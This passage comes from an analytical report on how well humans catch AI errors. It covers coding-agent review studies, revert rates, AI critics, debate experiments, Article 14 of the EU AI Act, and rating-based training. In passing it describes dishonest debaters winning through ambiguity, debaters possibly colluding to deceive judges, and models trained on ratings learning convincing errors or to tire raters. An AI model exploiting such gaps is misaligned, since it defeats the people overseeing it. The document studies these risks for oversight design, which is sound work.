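Very few people accepted the agent's work without further checking. They most often missed the defect because their checks couldn't have revealed it, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. The supplied example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge followed by an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero.

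Activity logs wouldn't have helped a company much in identifying which reviewers had missed a defect, because reviewers ran tests and asked questions in almost every case. Confidence ratings wouldn't have helped much either, since participants who missed a silent defect rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Time was a better guide. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. The difference is partly due to the time it takes to fix a defect, but it suggests that if an employer halves the time for each review, reviewers may miss some defects they would otherwise have caught.

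More skilled programmers did better here too. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the advanced group had only seven members. People who often delegated work to agents did no better or worse than others. This is weak evidence that using agents doesn't quickly make people worse at overseeing them, and that use alone doesn't make them better. With 36 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

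Feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defects more often. Part of the improvement probably came from suspicion. One participant said failing a task had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". That suspicion would wear off in a job where traps are rare.

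The effect of seeing a visible failure may wear off quickly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. The comparison is fragile because only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Overall, people caught about the same share of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure as afterwards. But if the result holds up, a single success is enough to undo much of the benefit of a warning, and agents that work well produce long runs of successes.

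### What a company's own figures can show

Companies that use coding agents have records of how often people approve an agent's actions or interrupt it. A high approval rate doesn't show whether anyone checked the actions, just as a hospital's log of approved reports doesn't show whether anyone checked the reports. Frequent interruptions could mean that people are catching dangerous actions or changing their minds about what they want.

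Another common measure is the revert rate, the share of code changes that programmers later undo. It only counts errors that somebody eventually noticed. If a team doubles its output with agents and its revert rate stays the same, its managers can't tell from that alone whether human review is as effective as before. The following invented figures show how review could get much worse without changing the revert rate.

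| Per month | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes submitted** | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| **Changes with an error** | 100 | 200 |
| **Errors caught in review** | 60 | 80 |
| **Errors found later and reverted** | 20 | 40 |
| **Errors nobody has found** | 20 | 80 |
| **Revert rate** | 2% | 2% |

The reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 60% to 40%, and four times as many errors remain in the software. The team's records show only that it still reverts 2% of its changes. An increase in errors that crash the program would probably raise this rate, so its stability is some evidence against such an increase. It is much weaker evidence about silent defects like the missing refunds, or security holes that nobody has exploited yet. Programmers may also fix a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it, and automatic tests may have caught errors that human reviewers missed.

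### The reviewer at work

Reviewers at work have some advantages over participants in laboratory studies. Professionals know more than volunteers, and both the mammogram and programming studies suggest that knowledge helps most when the AI is wrong. They can also ask a colleague, order another scan or run the program on real data, whereas the doctors in the heart-sound experiment had to choose between "normal" and "abnormal". They may care more about the outcome than someone answering a survey, although errors they don't anticipate are still hard to find.

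Employers can remove these advantages. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment* lists what clinicians need to oversee AI effectively: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. A radiologist with a quota of scans to finish by noon has the knowledge and perhaps the authority, but may lack the time.

In almost any job where the AI is good enough to be worth using, its errors are rare, which makes them harder for reviewers to catch. The volume of work that agents produce adds to the difficulty. Whether reviewers get better may depend on whether they find out what they missed. A programmer who learns about each missed defect within days may improve, as participants did in the second round, but a doctor who misses a bleed and sends the patient home may never find out.

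These studies support premise 3 in one respect, by showing that people with professional training also accept many wrong outputs. They provide much less evidence on whether explanations and confidence displays would help such people catch more errors. Only one of them, the study with nurses, varied an explanation, and nearly all of its participants were students. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, poorly and in between, and considering each kind of case separately. To show whether an aid helps professionals in ordinary conditions, researchers would also have to keep errors as rare as they are at work. If 1% of outputs are wrong, detecting a change from 50% to 30% in the share of errors caught would take about 9,300 outputs with the aid and another 9,300 without it.

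## Critiques, debates and divided tasks as help for reviewers

Most of the aids discussed so far come with an answer and give the reviewer reasons to believe it. Researchers in scalable oversight want to change the reviewer's job instead. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* describes the problem as how to reward an AI system correctly for behaviour that people can't efficiently judge. The methods these researchers propose replace a hard judgement with easier ones that people can make reliably. If these methods work, premise 2 is false, because oversight plans could use them in place of explanations and confidence displays.

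| Help | What the AI provides | What the reviewer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary explanation** | Reasons for its answer | Whether the answer is right |
| **Critique** | Alleged flaws in the answer | Whether each flaw is real |
| **Debate** | Arguments for two opposing answers | Which side is right |
| **Division of tasks** | The work, split into small parts | Whether each part is right |

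Researchers can test all of these methods with sandwiching, a design that compares AI-assisted non-experts with experts. When Bowman and colleagues used it on exam questions, the AI's help closed a little over half of the gap between non-experts and experts, but such a score measures accuracy rather than the catch rate.

### A model that looks for flaws

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic that OpenAI trained to review Python code written by ChatGPT. The critic quotes parts of a program and comments on what is wrong with each. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files in a folder called /safedir, and it checked this by looking at the start of the file's path. The critic pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. A programmer can confirm this in a minute by trying a path such as /safedir2/secrets.txt.

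Critiques should help reviewers because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. An ordinary explanation of a program might be that it restricts access by checking the path, which is true but gives the reviewer no reason to doubt the check.

Contractors produced most of the training data by adding subtle bugs to programs, describing each bug, and then rating several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained the critic on these ratings with RLHF. Because the contractors knew about the bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it, even if they would never have spotted it themselves. This makes it harder for the critic to earn a high rating with a convincing but mistaken critique, although the contractors did not know in advance whether any other flaws it alleged were real.

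McAleese and colleagues compared the critic with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The critic caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the critic's reviews to the contractors' 63% of the time.

Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but their reviews were no more complete than the critic's own. They helped mainly by deleting many of the critic's invented bugs and trivial complaints, which it produced much more often than people did. They added comments of their own less often, so they probably tended to miss the bugs that the critic missed.

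The experiment is good evidence that a critic can help experienced reviewers find errors. It is weaker evidence about the false-rejection rate, because every program in the main tests contained a known bug. It also had no group that saw an explanation instead of a critique, so it can't show how much better critiques are than explanations.

The flaws a critic invents matter more when real ones are rare. Suppose a critic reports a serious flaw in 80% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones.

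| Programs that are faulty | Faulty programs flagged, per 1,000 | Sound programs flagged, per 1,000 | Share of flagged programs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| **1%** | 8 | 198 | 4% |

False alarms do little harm if the reviewer can test each alleged flaw by running the program. But a critic might claim that a legal memo misreads a precedent, and a reviewer who doesn't know the law has to decide whether to believe the critic. The reviewer is then relying on the critic just as they would otherwise have relied on the memo. If most of the alarms are false, reviewers may also learn to ignore them, as Parasuraman and Riley's operators did.

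Silence from the critic can mislead too. If the critic flags a share c of the errors, the reviewer confirms a share h of those, and the reviewer finds a share u of the rest without help, then

catch rate = c × h + (1 − c) × u

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 50% of errors. A critic flags 60% of all errors, and the reviewer confirms nine in ten of those. If the reviewer searches just as hard as before for the errors the critic missed, the catch rate rises to 74%. If the reviewer stops searching whenever the critic finds nothing, the catch rate is 54%, only 4 points higher than without the critic.

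A developer can adjust how readily a critic flags problems, just as a reviewer can have a higher or lower threshold for rejecting work. McAleese and colleagues did this with a search procedure that produced longer or shorter critiques. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more that did not exist. The researchers did not know which balance between the two would be best for training a model.

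They also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. People who reviewed the answers in which the critic reported a problem agreed in 24% of cases that it had found something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. The difference overstates how much reading a critique helps, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group, and those were probably worse to begin with. Even so, a critic that directs people to suspicious answers is useful if they have time to review only a few.

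### Two models and a judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) studied debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers and states how likely each one is.
2. Each debater writes an opening statement for its assigned answer without seeing the other's.
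3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn.
4. The judge updates the probabilities and either asks for another round, at a small cost to their score, or ends the debate.

Debate favours the truth if, in the researchers' words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A person reading an ordinary explanation has to think of the objections themselves, whereas in a debate an opponent who knows as much as the speaker has an incentive to supply them. The judge also doesn't need to know which answer the system would have given, so they have no verdict to defer to.

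Early experiments with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one human-written argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text, and the arguments didn't improve their accuracy. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments. All its judges had limited time to look at the text and saw extracts that the debaters had chosen. They were right 75% of the time with the extracts alone and 72% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As with the quotations in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, adding an argument to the evidence didn't make people more accurate.

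Michael and colleagues made the judges more dependent on the debaters by not letting them see the text, a science-fiction story, at all. The debaters had read the story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, some judges talked to a single adviser who argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with AI debaters, and improved their arguments by generating 16 at a time and keeping the one another model rated most persuasive.

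| Experiment | Who argued | Judges right with one adviser | Judges right with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Michael and colleagues** | People, mostly student debaters | 74% | 84% |
| **Michael and colleagues** | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| **Khan and colleagues** | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4 may have failed to help because it was bad at both lying and debating. When it argued for a wrong answer as a single adviser, judges rejected that answer 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the adviser was human. In debates it often repeated quotations it had already used. Judges were ten points more accurate with Khan's stronger debaters than with a single adviser, the same gain as with human debaters.

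Khan's judges scored 60% with no help, but much of the gain over that figure must come from learning what was in the story. Comparing debate with a single adviser is a better test, because both groups received information about the text. The test is still artificial because, as *Confirmation bias* points out, always agreeing with such an adviser leads to low accuracy, whereas agreeing with a real system that is usually right works well. Judges could therefore be more accurate with a given method than with the adviser, but less accurate than if they simply agreed with a real system.

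Debate could still be useful for catching errors. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and a judge who doesn't know its answer picks the right side of a debate 88% of the time, whether the system is right or wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would reject 44 of the 50 wrong ones and 114 of the 950 right ones. The judge's decisions would be less accurate than accepting every answer, but the sensitivity (d′) is about 2.35, higher than for any group in the earlier tables. An organisation could find most of the errors by rechecking only the 158 rejected answers, fewer than a sixth of the total.

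This estimate rests on a favorable assumption about the debater arguing for the correct answer. In these experiments, that debater had access to the story and could look up the evidence. When a real system makes a mistake, a second copy of it may make the same mistake and be unable to give the argument that would refute it. Shi and colleagues found that even models from different companies share many mistakes.

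The verified quotations were also essential. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater on the wrong side could make up a story in which its answer was correct. A judge who hasn't read the text couldn't tell. Debates about science or law would need an equally reliable way to check the evidence.

Debate judges can also make mistakes familiar from research on reliance. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the debates judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in a third, the judge had ended the debate too soon. Rhetoric and style misled judges in 8% of these debates. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Better debaters might correct that, but they can do little about a judge who isn't paying attention.

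### Debate experiments since 2025

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions, as they rarely do about a science-fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether factual claims were true. Each session took about 11 minutes and involved either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. The adviser again argued for the wrong side about half the time.

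People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they talked to a single adviser.

| | Wrong answer rejected | Right answer rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before hearing one adviser** | 61% | 38% | 0.58 |
| **After hearing one adviser** | 37% | 16% | 0.67 |
| **Before a debate** | 63% | 37% | 0.67 |
| **After a debate** | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |

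(In the first two rows, the answer is the one the adviser argued for. Debaters argue for both answers, so the last two rows are calculated from overall accuracy. They assume that judges do equally well whichever answer a system would have given.)

The single adviser had much the same effect as an ordinary explanation. People became hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones but much less willing to disagree, and the catch rate fell by 24 percentage points. Debate made them better at telling the answers apart without making them defer to either side. This is the clearest evidence here that debate usefully changes the reviewer's task.

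People with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Sceptics were about five points more accurate with debate, but that difference could have been due to chance. When people with mainstream views started with a right answer and a single adviser argued against it, only 40% kept it.

The judges did not become very good at estimating their own accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the probability someone gives and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after talking to an adviser. An organisation would therefore have learned little from their stated confidence in either case.

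A newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), tested debate on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, which was statistically significant, and those who started with low confidence benefited more. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 this is no evidence of a real effect. The main comparison is with the judges' own earlier beliefs, so the gain might partly come from reading about the subject in any form.

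Other recent results are less favourable. A single exchange of opposing arguments didn't significantly help the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study, and the paired arguments in *Confirmation bias* seemed to help only when the model was wrong. Jain and colleagues read the earlier experiments as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise observes that debate researchers often study judges who lack decisive evidence. It also notes that debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser in earlier work with AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic.

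That pattern makes sense if debate helps mainly by supplying evidence. When a judge hasn't read a story, a debater can quote the right passage, and having an opponent makes that passage harder to hide. A judge who has the whole proof but can't follow it needs a different kind of help. More capable systems will probably have read more than their reviewers and also reason in ways that people find hard to follow. We have learned much more about the first of these advantages from experiments with people.

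### Parts small enough to check

An AI system could divide a report into claims for a reviewer to check one at a time against their sources, and somebody would then combine the results. This makes each decision smaller, and a false claim is easier to notice alone than in the middle of a fluent argument. Explanations, by contrast, usually give the reviewer more to read.

Dividing a task also creates more chances for false alarms. Suppose a report has 100 parts, and the reviewer catches 90% of wrong parts and rejects 2% of correct ones. If one part is wrong, the reviewer will probably catch it but will also reject about two correct parts. Even if the whole report is correct, the reviewer will reject at least one part 87% of the time. Somebody therefore has to recheck the rejected parts before rejecting the whole report.

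The more serious difficulty is that some errors aren't in any of the parts, such as an omitted drug trial or a conclusion that doesn't follow. Approving an agent's actions one at a time also divides a task, which is why a supervisor could miss a password leak that no single action revealed. To catch such errors, a reviewer must also check how the parts fit together, which may be as hard as the original task.

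Evidence from experiments with people is mixed. Jain and colleagues cite Vaccaro's meta-analysis to support the idea that people and AI are more likely to do well together when the AI does some of the subtasks instead of the whole task. Shi and colleagues' results with divided tasks were less encouraging, but Gemini had filled in many of the parts, so their study didn't test people checking every part themselves. In Jain's own study, the AI worked claim by claim, but people still rated whole sentences.

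Debate could greatly reduce the work of checking a divided task. Khan and colleagues explain that in the original 2018 proposal for debate, the judge needs to check only one component to settle the whole dispute. One debater sets out an argument in steps, the opponent chooses the step it thinks is false, and they divide that step again until it is small enough for a person to check. If each round splits the disputed part into ten, three rounds narrow an argument of 1,000 steps to one, and the judge does not have to read the other 999.

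Debate only works if the opponent can find the faulty step in an argument. AISI cites earlier experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. An honest debater might know that the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument is false but be unable to show the judge where it goes wrong. Picking a step at random would succeed one time in 1,000. Reviewers face the same problem when an explanation has a hidden flaw, but in these debates even an expert opponent can't find it.

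Researchers have proposed remedies for both tricks. To deal with ambiguous language, a debater could cross-examine an earlier version of its opponent, from before the opponent could change what it meant. This is easier with software than with people because software can be saved and copied. For hidden flaws, theorists have worked out a different form of debate and the conditions under which it would avoid the problem. AISI lists testing it with human participants as future work.

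### Debate when the judge is much weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well debate works as the capability gap grows, using language models of different strengths as debaters and judges. They measured general ability by each model's Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess, on a public leaderboard. With a gap of 400 points, the Elo formula predicts that the stronger side will win about 91% of the time.

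At that gap, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. The estimated rate fell further for larger gaps. These estimates come from curves fitted to the models' results, not from direct measurement, and they apply to the best version of a scheme in which trusted models supervise slightly stronger ones, which then supervise stronger ones still.

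Debate becomes almost useless when the judge is far behind the debaters, which on its face supports premise 4. But Engels and colleagues also found that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, at least on the main set of questions. The fall in success therefore seems to come from weak judges rather than more persuasive debaters. If people behaved like these judges, someone who can judge debates between today's models might do about as well with more capable debaters.

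Other studies with AI judges had similar results. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also found higher accuracy with stronger debaters, although the effect was small. These results favour debate over ordinary explanations, because as models improve, their explanations may become more convincing without making judges more accurate.

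All of this assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Khan and colleagues note that the companies that built their debaters had trained them to be honest, so debates between deceptive models could turn out differently.

AI judges may also be a poor guide to how human judges perform. In the 2026 experiment on scientific discoveries, people improved after debates but weaker AI models did not. In Rahman and colleagues' study, by contrast, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Engels's curves therefore can't be used to estimate a human catch rate, because the estimate could be too high or too low.

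### Studying the people who judge

Irving and Askell anticipated this difficulty in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argue that developers who want AI to do what people want must study people, because the success of their methods depends on human reasoning, emotion and bias. They also argue that only experiments can show how these affect people's judgements. A passage reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI on why we need social scientists* adds that such experiments shouldn't have to wait for better AI. Problems on the human side may appear only in realistic settings, such as a conversation about values, which the AI of the time couldn't handle.

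Researchers can get around this by having people play the part of the AI. Michael and colleagues hired student debaters for this purpose. From GPT-4's results alone, they would have concluded that debate had no advantage. AISI recommends the same approach for methods that current models can't carry out.

AISI's agenda also includes the question of how to train a model on ratings from people who know less than it does and make systematic mistakes. Random mistakes matter less because they tend to cancel out. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 84% of the time. But on a question where a common misconception leaves each rater right only 30% of the time, their majority is right 16% of the time. Hiring more raters would lower that figure further, and a model trained on their ratings would learn the misconception.

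AISI suggests giving more weight to confident raters, and Khan's results support this. Debate judgements made with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. But Michael's judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident, and Rahman's were most overconfident when their confidence exceeded 80%. Weighting by confidence would help with some judges and amplify the mistakes of others, so developers would have to measure how well their own raters' confidence predicts accuracy.

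AISI also asks whether raters should have more time to reflect, discuss their answers with each other, or question the model directly. Measures like these don't always help. In *Confirmation bias*, online research made people more confident even in the AI's wrong answers, and Khan's judges did no better when they could question the debaters than when they only read the transcript.

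## Oversight plans and how much each depends on a reviewer catching errors

Premise 2 is that plans for overseeing AI need reviewers to catch errors using explanations or confidence displays. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes the belief behind such plans, that a human stays in control, and traces it through the AI Act, the EU's data protection law, and company policies promising that a person reviews every output before a customer sees it. But the term "human oversight" covers quite different jobs. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and handles exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

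In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that using words like "oversight" and "control" vaguely in regulation could undermine attempts to design or evaluate supervised systems. The table sorts plans by what happens to an error after a person misses it, since this largely determines how much it matters if reviewers catch few errors.

| Kind of plan | What a person does | What happens to a missed error |
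|---|---|---|
| **Review of single decisions** | Accepts or rejects each output | It takes effect |
| **Ratings for training** | Scores a sample of outputs | The model may learn to repeat it |
| **Ratings for evaluation** | Scores a sample of outputs | The model looks better than it is |
| **AI monitor with escalation** | Judges flagged cases, audits samples, writes rules | It takes effect, and if the monitor missed it too, probably no person ever sees it |

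### Article 14 and review of single decisions

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to turning premise 2 into law. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

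- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

Only the item about interpretation mentions anything like an explanation, and that is just an example, so a provider could instead give overseers evidence without a verdict. The item about automation bias requires only awareness, which is a weak defence if awareness makes reviewers more suspicious but no better at spotting errors.

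The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them accepts 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 36%. If they both mistake the same lookalikes for matches, the figure stays close to 60%. The rule has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where requiring two confirmations is considered disproportionate under the law.

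Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that one be present, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. For systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027 contracts, if anything, will determine whether the human fallback exists in practice.

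If overseeing a system "effectively" under Article 14 means catching most of its dangerous errors, the reliance findings suggest that many arrangements would break the rule, though not that the rule is bad. But Langer and colleagues note that a clear standard for effective oversight is still hard to define. Jain and colleagues describe complementarity as a requirement for effective oversight under Article 14, and see little reason to keep people in most decisions without it. This standard seems too strict for a rule about risk, since review can prevent serious harm even when it lowers accuracy.

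Even a diligent reviewer can catch errors only in the cases they see. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a system in which AI extracts information from CVs, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, while human resources staff make the final decision. Suppose 500 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 shortlisted applications. The recruiter can reject a weak candidate on the shortlist but will never see a strong one whom the system ranked 300th. To catch any wrongful exclusions, the recruiter would have to read a sample of the other 480 applications.

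### Green's objection and the replies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction, such as a judge deciding whether to follow its advice to release a defendant before trial. The EU's data protection law, for instance, restricts significant decisions based solely on automation. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that rely on facial recognition.

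Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies as a result legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them, because officials feel safe adopting a tool that somebody will check. When the tool does harm, vendors and agencies can blame the frontline worker who approved the decision. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

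An algorithm with human review can leave people worse off than staff deciding alone, even if reviewers catch a fair number of its errors. Suppose the staff of a benefits office wrongly refuse 500 of every 10,000 claims. The office then adopts an algorithm that wrongly refuses 1,000, and staff who review the refusals reverse 400 of those. That leaves 600 wrongful refusals, 100 more than when staff decided the claims themselves.

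Whether mandated review is to blame for those 100 depends on what the office would have done without it. If the promise of review persuaded officials to adopt the algorithm, Green is right that the policy did harm. If they would have adopted it anyway, perhaps to save money, review prevented 400 wrongful refusals and caused none. Policy documents give some support to Green's view, since several permit an algorithm only if a person is involved. But they can't show how many agencies would otherwise have rejected or improved the algorithm.

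Green would let government agencies use algorithms with human oversight only after they justify doing so. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. It would then publish this justification and wait for public review and approval. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency shouldn't use it, with or without a reviewer. Testing the proposed oversight would have shown the benefits office that its staff did better without the algorithm.

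Defenders of mandated review can reply that a good law doesn't let a provider make up for an inaccurate system by adding a reviewer. On paper, the AI Act doesn't allow this, because it also has requirements for risk management, data quality and accuracy. Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people have responsibility but no power to prevent harm. They propose adding further layers of oversight. While a radiologist corrects single reports, developers study results over days or weeks and retrain the tool, and compliance officers enforce the rules. Studying results over time could reveal that a tool often misses bleeds in one group of patients. But if developers learn about errors only from radiologists' corrections, their data won't include the errors that radiologists miss. They need another source, such as later scans or patients'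 outcomes.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in American rules for government AI. He wants agencies to test whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. He reports that in his own research, tools designed for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a tool later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to detect even obvious errors. If this is common, users who catch errors when a system is introduced may miss them a year later, so agencies should repeat the test.

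For plans of this kind, the findings on reliance rule out using an untested reviewer as the main safeguard, but they don't rule out using a tested one. The test would plant errors in cases reviewed at the normal pace of work and measure the catch rate for severe errors separately. For example, if reviewers caught 80% of errors with ten minutes per case but 40% with their usual three, they would need more time, and better explanations from the AI might help little.

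Testers should also find out whether reviewers are free to reject outputs. If accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a conversation with a manager, reviewers have a reason to accept. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists two remedies: requiring written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. An organisation can also check how often managers reverse rejections, and whether reviewers who reject more outputs fall behind on their targets.

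### Ratings that train and evaluate models

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that people's judgements are critical at every stage of developing and using AI, from selecting training data and learning people's preferences to auditing systems and overseeing them once deployed. Shi and colleagues cite the paper for their claim that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". Voudouris and colleagues identify five bottlenecks: biased judgement that varies with context, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what might have happened instead, and too little expertise to verify the work.

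When developers train a model on people's ratings, as in RLHF, approving an error makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. One missed error makes little difference, because training averages over many ratings. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Catching only 40% of errors would be alarming in a hospital, but training would still favour right answers, when the model can produce them, because raters approve them more often.

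When a model can't find the answer, raters may reward it for giving a wrong one. Suppose they approve an honest "I couldn't find the answer" 30% of the time and a convincing wrong answer twice as often. They would have to catch more than 70% of the convincing wrong answers for the honest response to get more approval.

Developers could instead punish caught errors more heavily. Suppose an approved answer earns 1 point, a rejected answer loses 9, and an admission of failure always earns 0.3. With the same raters, a wrong answer now averages −3 points. But raters also reject 10% of right answers, so right answers average zero and the model would do best by always admitting failure. If raters rejected only 2% of right answers, those answers would average 0.8 points and the scheme would work. Heavy penalties can make up for a low catch rate, but only if raters seldom reject right answers.

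Training can also lower the catch rate without any change in the raters. Suppose a model makes two kinds of error equally often, and raters catch 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The overall catch rate is 45%. Training discourages the first kind much more strongly, and if only the second kind remains, the catch rate falls to 10%. Developers who measure the catch rate before training may therefore greatly overestimate what it is afterwards, as they would have for the models that Wen and colleagues trained.

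When developers use ratings to compare models, missed errors blur the difference between a better model and a more convincing one. The approval a model receives is

approval = a × (1 − false-rejection rate) + (1 − a) × (1 − catch rate)

where *a* is the share of its answers that are right. In these invented cases, raters reject 10% of right answers.

| Model | Answers that are right | Catch rate | Approval |
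|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 70% | 40% | 81% |
| **More accurate** | 80% | 40% | 84% |
| **More convincing** | 70% | 20% | 87% |

A developer who judged models by approval would choose the third model, which is no more accurate than the original. A developer who knew both rates could calculate accuracy from approval, but would have to measure the catch rate again for each model.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies partly on human ratings. It proposes amplified oversight to help people give good training signals, and adds monitoring and access restrictions to limit the harm if a model turns out misaligned anyway. With these added protections, a rater's mistake doesn't always defeat the whole plan. Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, write that human raters will have to improve as AI improves, and suggest assistance that teaches raters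 instead of only helping with the current answer. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using such scalable oversight methods in production.

Human ratings are least reliable for alignment research, which might one day produce a replacement for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI agents that do this research, including research used to judge whether a new system is safe. People can't tell good work from bad on many of these tasks, so human approval "does not indicate correctness". An overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. One alternative is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and rely on what they learn carrying over to tasks that people can't. Raters then have an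 easier job, but the developer still needs some hard tasks with known answers to check whether the learning carried over.

The reliance findings weaken oversight plans that use ratings. Such a plan fails if raters consistently prefer a convincing error to a right answer or an honest admission, but the findings matter little where developers can mark the work automatically. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should use approval for oversight only if they audit it against independent measures, because a model trained on ratings from tired or inattentive people may learn to encourage the conditions that tire or distract them. Developers could test raters by mixing answers of known quality into their ordinary work, with the wrong answers taken from the newest model. They could then check whether training on the ratings made the model more accurate on questions the raters never saw.

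### When AI does most of the checking

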